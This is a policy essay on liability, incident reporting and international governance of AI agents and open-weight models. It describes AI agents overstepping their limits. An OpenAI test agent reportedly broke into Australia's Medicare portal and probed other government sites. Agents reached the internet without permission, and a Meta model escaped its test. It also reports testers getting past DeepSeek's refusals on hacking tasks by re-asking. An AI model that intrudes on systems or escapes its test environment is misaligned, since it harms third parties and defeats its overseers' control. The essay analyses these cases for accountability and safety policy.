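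OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also described the agent's contact with three other government sites, including the health institute's, as "entirely normal". That description is hard to reconcile with the later account of a failed attempt to get non-public data there.

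OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after recording it. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

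| Question | What the law provided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Whom must the company tell? | No general duty on a developer to report its agent's intrusion; data-breach rules mainly bind whoever holds the personal information | OpenAI emailed the agency after 83 days |
| Who investigates? | Police and cyber agencies, under their ordinary powers | A government taskforce, with a parliamentary hearing on 6 October |
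| Who pays? | A negligent company, if the agency can prove a loss the law recognises | No claim for compensation is publicly known |
| Whom can a court punish? | Whoever intentionally gained access, knowing it was unauthorised | Officials considered a police referral; no charge is publicly known |

The prime minister's department leads the taskforce, with help from Australia's cyber intelligence agency and AI Safety Institute, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. California's reporting rule probably didn't apply, because nobody was hurt.

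The missing duty to tell the victim would be easy to write. American states require a driver who hits a parked car to find the owner or leave a note, and in *California v. Byers* (1971) the Supreme Court upheld a law that made drivers identify themselves after an accident. If a developer had to warn the owner of any system its model had entered within 72 hours, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the intrusion would require a separate duty to monitor agents while they run. Australia's government intends to introduce an AI safety law in 2027 and could include both duties.

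### Intent, carelessness and defects

Computer-crime law is hard to apply to the Medicare case because it depends on a person's intent. Australia's offence of unauthorised access requires an intentional act and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also generally requires intentional access. A court cannot try an AI agent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted this one to break in. Australian law lets a court attribute intent to a company whose culture tolerated the offence. OpenAI's staff had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but knowing about that risk is very different from tolerating a break-in.

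The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would change the state of mind required for liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) covered the bill on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Businesses that run agents would be liable if they knowingly ran one that "recklessly causes" damage. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as Critical, so a trial over Astra would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. "Had reason to know" would be easier to defend as a standard in a civil suit than for an offence that Murphy says could send executives to prison, where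 it is a low bar.

A victim suing for negligence does not have to prove intent, but must show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law recognises. Foreseeability can be hard to establish because companies can argue that nobody could have predicted what an autonomous system would do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of *AB 316* (2025) that courts might struggle with this. AB 316, which has been law since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, though after the summer's disclosures a developer would have trouble arguing that about a break-in.

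Fault is also hard to prove, because the developer holds the logs. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, and an English court let him recover damages without showing who had been careless, because barrels don't normally fall from warehouses unless someone has been. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Anat Lior applies similar reasoning to a self-driving car that runs a red light. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* would let a jury hear a case without further proof of fault when a model behaves much like a human criminal. It would also extend the duty of care to some purely economic losses, for which courts often refuse damages. That matters for most of the 2026 break-ins, in which victims lost staff time and money but nobody was injured.

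Product liability can make a company pay for a defective product even if it was careful. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let such a claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. But the doctrine applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI had not supplied the Medicare agent to anyone. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would declare frontier models to be products, which would settle whether software counts as one. A court might still ask whether a model that only the developer's staff use has reached the market.

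### Developer, business, tester and user

OpenAI developed the Medicare agent, ran it and gave it the task, so no one else shared the blame. Responsibility is harder to assign when a business buys an agent from a developer and lets its staff or customers use it.

| Party | What it controls | When it should probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards and monitoring | The agent breaks in although nobody asked it to |
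| Deploying business | Passwords, permissions and human approval | It gave the agent access the task didn't need |
| Testing contractor | The isolation of the test and the choice of targets | It left the test connected to the internet |
| User | The instructions | The user asked for a break-in, or saw one and let it continue |

Lior thinks developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the companies that host or deploy a model when their choices contribute to the failure. A business can be held responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

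Contracts can shift the cost afterwards. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause does not bind a stranger whose server the agent attacks, so the stranger can still sue the developer. The developer may then demand reimbursement from the customer, who has no access to the model's training. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability.

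The bills in Congress divide liability differently. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would let a victim collect full damages from either the developer or the deploying business if both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would let a deploying business ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. That is better for small businesses, but it should not protect a business that ignored a warning. Pearson (2026) would go further and shield end users from negligence claims because AI models are unpredictable. This argument is good for someone who asks an agent to book a holiday,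 but weaker for a bank that runs thousands of agents and can afford to supervise them.

If testing contractors alone had to pay for escapes such as that of Meta's Muse model, small firms might stop doing the tests that legislators want. It would be fairer for the developer to pay the victim first and then recover a share from the contractor if it was careless.

### What the CLAIM Act would change

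Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). National Law Review reports that they could bring a federal claim when an AI system harmed them through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it, and that state law would stay in place. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

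In a case like Medicare's, the court would ask whether a person could lawfully have done what the agent did. A human researcher who tricked a government server into running commands after being denied access would probably have broken the law. The victim would have to prove harm, such as the cost of investigating, but not that OpenAI intended the agent's actions or had been careless. A foreign agency might also have to persuade an American court that the statute protected it.

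Employers already face a similar rule. A delivery company normally pays when its driver carelessly hits someone on the job, however well it trained him. But that rule applies only if the driver did something wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses two solutions. A court can judge the agent's actions as if a human had performed them, or the law can give AI agents duties of their own. Trahan's draft takes the first approach. The essay argues for the second because AI agents may think and act very differently from people. Treating an agent's actions as a human's works well for hacking or theft but less well for fraud, which depends on what the offender believed.

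Supporters of strict liability also argue that making developers pay for all the harm a dangerous test causes gives them a reason to ask whether the test is worth running at all. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care can run the test and leave strangers to bear any remaining losses.

According to The Fulcrum, the White House framework of March 2026 opposed holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and warned against open-ended liability. The first objection has some force against a broad version of the CLAIM Act. If a criminal tricked an AI agent into robbing a bank, the developer might have to pay for the criminal's choice, because the agent's conduct would be unlawful if a person did it. Congress could reduce the developer's share of liability in such cases, while keeping it liable for safeguards that were too easy to defeat.

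A single judgment could ruin a smaller developer. The Future of Life Institute would limit its product liability bill to models trained with 10²⁶ operations, which leaves out most start-ups. Open-weight developers cannot monitor or switch off the copies that other people run. Blackburn's draft would partly address this by treating a business that substantially modifies a product as its developer. A company that removes a model's safeguards would then answer for the result, although the original developer might still have to explain why the safeguards were so easy to remove.

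### Insurance and harms nobody can pay for

A developer could insure against ordinary claims, but insurers prefer risks that are independent of each other, and one flaw in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies. Better incident records would help insurers set prices, though they can learn little about a catastrophe from records of small break-ins.

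Liability also weakens as a deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a developer can pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It saves society $10 billion on average. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose only that much, so the safeguard saves the developer only $1 billion on average. Because that is less than the safeguard costs, a company that cared only about money would skip it.

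Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts could correct this by adding punitive damages in smaller cases. If a break-in did $1 million of damage and the same behaviour had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster, the punitive damages would be $100 million. A judge would struggle to estimate that probability. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, and in this example they would be a hundred times the loss.

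Another approach is to pool liability, as the American nuclear industry does. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, and after a large accident all of them contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at that amount. A similar fund would give AI developers a financial reason to care about each other's safety. It could not cover a trillion-dollar disaster, so for harms on that scale, rules that prevent accidents matter much more than the right to sue afterward.

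### Getting the facts out

Victims can't sue over an intrusion they don't know about. The Super Intelligence Force's October warning against late reports does little about this, since no new penalty backs it. House Democrats' request for reports within 48 hours covers misalignment as well as safety incidents. If it had existed in August, OpenAI would have been asked to report the Medicare breach to Congress by 14 August. Australia might still not have been told, because the request doesn't mention telling the victim. A committee can subpoena existing records once Democrats take control in January, but only a statute could create a lasting duty to report new incidents.

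The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger powers. It can compel companies to hand over documents and act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that publicly promised controls it didn't have could therefore face an FTC case even though the promise was voluntary. But the commission generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, though it usually keeps its investigations confidential. More than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI by mid-August to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported.

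None of these bodies exists mainly to explain AI accidents. After an air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board works out the probable cause, and the law keeps its report out of lawsuits for damages, so people have less reason to be guarded with investigators. An AI equivalent would need reliable logs. Senator Warner's office (2026) has drafted a bill that would require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do. But it would also let users delete those records, which could destroy evidence that a third party needs.

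Employees may know about a failure long before investigators do. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections would probably not have covered an OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn the Australian government in August, because the Medicare breach posed no obvious risk of catastrophe and the act does not cover reports to foreign governments. The act may not protect contractors either, although outside firms do much of the testing.

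The June draft of the Great American AI Act would extend leading state protections for whistleblowers against retaliation nationwide, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Anthropic's bill also protects whistleblowers, as Baker Botts notes. But companies have other ways to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after reporters revealed it. A federal law should therefore cover former staff and contractors, and let them warn a system's owner that a model has entered it.

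### When the mistake is an official's

Officials can also get a decision about a model wrong. Suppose the government reviews a model and raises no objection, and someone then uses it to help shut down a hospital. The hospital could try to sue the United States, but federal law bars most claims over decisions that involve an official's judgment about policy. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine argued that officials had licensed it without required safety data. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 contains few mandatory rules, so a binding federal standard would make both officials and companies easier to hold to account.

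If the government wrongly blocks a developer's model, a court may lift the order, but the company would struggle to recover lost sales because the law that permits many suits against the government excludes claims for interference with contracts. The Center for American Progress suggests disclosure, court review and a congressional override for any restriction, whichever legal power officials use. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand, as Anthropic's draft does, would protect a company better than compensation years later. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so this need not prevent a quick response.

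Accountability is weakest when officials make a developer alter a model. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because his escape hatch opened outward against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about but the government didn't. A developer that removed a safeguard on the Pentagon's orders might use the same defence. The government could then claim its own immunity, and an injured civilian might have nobody to sue. Congress could prevent this by requiring a named official to sign any such order and by making the United States pay for any resulting harm.

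## Whether guardrails can hold across borders and for open-weight models

A US government order has little force over a developer in Beijing and none over a copy of a model on somebody's own computer. A national guardrail can therefore fail if someone builds a similar model in another country, or if a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can run and alter it. The two often happen together, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

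A government can still set terms for foreign models offered to customers in its territory, as the EU AI Act does. But a criminal elsewhere could attack a European hospital with a model that nobody offered in Europe.

### What still works after publication

Filters, access limits and recall depend on the developer controlling the machines that run the model, so they stop working once the developer publishes the weights. Trained refusals come with the weights, but users can often remove them with further training. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

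The most useful measures come before a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can test the model and decide to keep it closed, or offer defenders a hosted version for some months first. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. Their models resisted a good deal of later training on such text, though they could still use dangerous information in a user's prompt. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as repairing it.

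After a model's weights are published, cloud companies and model-sharing sites can refuse to host it, police can prosecute people who misuse it, and hospitals can fix their software, but none of these measures restores the developer's control.

### How long a limit on closed models lasts

Limits on closed models still gain some time, because the best closed models are ahead of the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index. On that index, the best open-weight model available each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 was an average of four months behind the best closed models. Epoch counted an open model as matching an earlier closed model if the closed model was not clearly better. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the average lag rises to six months.

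AISI's July 2026 comparison covered only cyber tasks. It used 70 short exercises and several simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the exercises, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap widened after July.

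| Measurement | What it covers | Lag | When an open equivalent of a closed model released on 1 January would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test | May to July |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months | May to August |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months | July to August |

If a rule keeps a closed model's hacking skills from the public, people can still download a model with similar skills roughly four to seven months later. If officials restricted such a closed model for a year, for at least the last five months they would mostly be denying it to people who obey the rules. The two-week delay of GPT-5.6 used only a small part of those four to seven months.

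This estimate assumes that the lag stays the same, that developers keep publishing their best weights, and that equal test scores mean equal usefulness to an attacker. Any of these could be wrong. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Epoch's four months would then be closer to eight. The estimate also assumes that the restriction doesn't slow the developers who are behind. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they are right, keeping the stronger model private would delay those companies too.

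Open models may take longer to match large jumps in ability. AISI saw some of its biggest ever increases in cyber ability in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its lag figure doesn't predict whether open models will match them. Adding that lag to April would have put the match between August and November. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American test found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the American leaders on offensive cyber tasks, although it was the best open model tested so far.

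Lower running costs can also make an open-weight model more dangerous than its lag in ability suggests. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek.

A few months' warning helps defenders much less if people install updates late, because security fixes can help attackers. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before users receive the update. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to develop a working attack for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

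### Why the American review leaves open models out

The unpublished federal framework for reviewing models before release doesn't cover open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

One practical reason is that the review depends on developers wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and a Chinese company has little reason to care about that. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

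Open models also have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers can study its inner workings. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't. The Hugging Face case shows that open models can help technically skilled defenders, but most hospitals don't have that skill.

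The argument against the exclusion is that it leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo. American companies publish weights too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4. A 30-day review would be more valuable for a dangerous open model than for an equally dangerous closed one, which the developer could still withdraw. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thinks the exclusion could also help Chinese open-source companies.

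The administration has also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, cutting off access to the models through a trade blacklist, or advising against their use. These measures could protect American customers from a model with hidden flaws, but they would do little to stop a foreign criminal who has already downloaded it. A voluntary review of American developers' open models near the frontier would be a fairly small addition to the existing scheme, and a better use of officials' time than another review of a closed model with good safeguards.

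### What governments have promised each other

American review can't restrain foreign developers, so stronger limits on them would need their own governments' help. International efforts so far have mostly produced meetings:

| Effort | What it commits anyone to do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Meet again and exchange views on risks and benefits | Any agreed limit on models |
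| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Set up the channel | A published definition of an incident and a duty to report one |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | By the American account, keep humans involved in military decisions | A published text and any way to check |
| UN scientific panel | Its members write reports | Power to recommend particular policies |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Hold meetings of governments and others | Binding decisions |
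| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Nothing | A resolution |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Nothing; it asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026 | An agreement between governments |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September. The Council can bind all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so their agreement matters more than the number of countries that want rules.

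Even in their September agreement, the United States and China used different wording. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *Trump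 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

China's account was more cautious. It mentioned preventing risks and keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The Czech outlet also asks whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but clearer understanding that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

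The Taiwanese news group UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. No agreed text from it is publicly known. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

### An incident channel needs incidents to report

The channel is the most concrete of these promises. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and got into the control system of a Chinese power station, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an attack. A prompt explanation from Washington, with technical evidence, could stop them from retaliating.

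But the US government can pass on only what it knows, and no general federal law requires a developer to report an event like the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but mainly incidents that affect their own systems, so a developer whose agent had broken into someone else's system might not have to report it.

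EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That focus would be manageable, but it could repeat the weakness of the American state laws, under which a company may not have to report anything until someone is hurt. A better trigger would be any unauthorised entry into the other country's critical systems, even if it did no damage.

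A channel between governments also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical staff might survive a political quarrel better, because answering a call would not be a public gesture by either government.

### China's rules and its position

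China regulates AI services more directly than the United States does. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Providers must also keep their models' answers within political limits. But the measures exempt research and development of AI that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they don't directly cover a model escaping during testing or the publication of weights for foreigners to download. Official guidance from September 2025 lists loss of control and help with weapons among the risks, but it isn't binding.

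At the White House in September, Xi said the US and China had the capability and responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He repeated the point in Shenzhen. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation at the Shenzhen summit.

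After speaking to people on China's negotiating side and others, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account that belongs to China's state broadcaster, proposed three subjects for the US-China talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a shared classification of risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI governance. It also says there should be consequences for failing to report, which goes beyond anything either government has announced. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the talks should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. These ideas are compatible with American proposals for hazard levels and incident reports, though a commentary isn't a negotiating offer.

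China's main complaint is about chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced processors. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Before the restriction, the Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from data centres it rents abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

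Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that lost 40% of its computing power would fall roughly six months further behind. This assumes that chip controls are perfectly enforced and that the developer finds no replacement chips, so the real effect would probably be smaller. Even so, chip controls may hold open models back for longer than any rule on American releases would, while making Beijing somewhat less willing to cooperate.

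### When access depends on Washington

The June export controls showed foreign customers how quickly the American government could cut off their access to a model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, which advises businesses abroad to plan for losing American models without warning. The firm also notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' nationalities. Next time, Anthropic might be able to cut off only foreigners, which would make such an order much easier for officials to issue.

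A foreign government had even less protection than an American customer. Its citizens couldn't vote out the American officials responsible, and the Commerce Department owed it no explanation. The first organisations to regain access were American, so a hospital in an allied country had to wait, even though it might face the same hackers.

For countries that buy their AI from the United States, control over access affects sovereignty as well as safety. Reddy makes this point from India in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, and describes the American approach as having shifted from protecting the public from AI to using AI to strengthen the nation. India could try to train its own frontier model, but few countries can afford to. Contracts with several suppliers help little if all the suppliers are American.

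An open-weight model is an obvious alternative, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. The customer gets a model some months behind the best closed ones, has to add safeguards itself, and may depend on a Chinese company for the next version. Many would accept these drawbacks for a system they can't do without. American restrictions can therefore increase demand for models that neither the American nor the Chinese government can recall. The United States could reduce this effect by promising allies notice of restrictions, reasons for them and a right of appeal, and by including allied hospitals and banks among the first trusted partners.

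### Whether rivalry makes restraint futile

Sceptics of cooperation between the US and China have good evidence. The two governments compete for military advantage, and China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be near the most the relationship allows. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

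This is a strong argument against expecting a joint slowdown soon, since the two countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as the companies. It is a much weaker argument against measures that help a country whatever its rival does. For example, properly isolating tests protects a developer's own computers, and warning a rival about a runaway agent may prevent retaliation. In 1972, while both were building missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, because neither wanted a collision to start a war.

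Misuse by criminals is a harder case. Chinese hospitals are vulnerable too, and their attackers can also use a published model. But the company that publishes it gains customers and prestige while others bear most of the harm. Kimi K3 helped the British and American testers develop attacks without refusing, so the shared interest has evidently not yet produced strong safeguards. Beijing could change this by requiring tests before publication. Chinese companies would be more likely to accept such a rule if American developers of open models faced the same one.

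### What verification would require

How hard a promise is to check depends on what it covers. Anyone can test a published model's abilities, as AISI and its American counterpart did with Kimi K3, but a test after publication can only warn defenders. To have a closed model checked before release, its developer would have to give a foreign or neutral examiner access while preventing the examiner from stealing the weights or learning how the company trained it.

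A limit on training would be easier to verify for the largest runs. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would occupy 30,000 such chips for about three months. Inspectors could use electricity consumption to look for data centres of that size, then count the chips and compare the operators' records with chip sales.

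Smaller training runs are a serious problem. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open models of early 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the state threshold and also below Europe's. About 3,000 chips could complete such a run in eight weeks, using roughly as much power as a modest ordinary data centre. An agreement that covered such models would need much more intrusive inspection, or tamper-resistant chips that recorded how their owners used them.

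The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be the hardest to verify. An inspector who saw an officer approve a strike could not tell whether the officer had judged the target or accepted everything the system recommended, and neither army would show its rival the records. The two governments could start with steps they can check without giving away secrets, such as running the same safety test on a published model and comparing results, or rehearsing an incident warning and timing the other side's reply.
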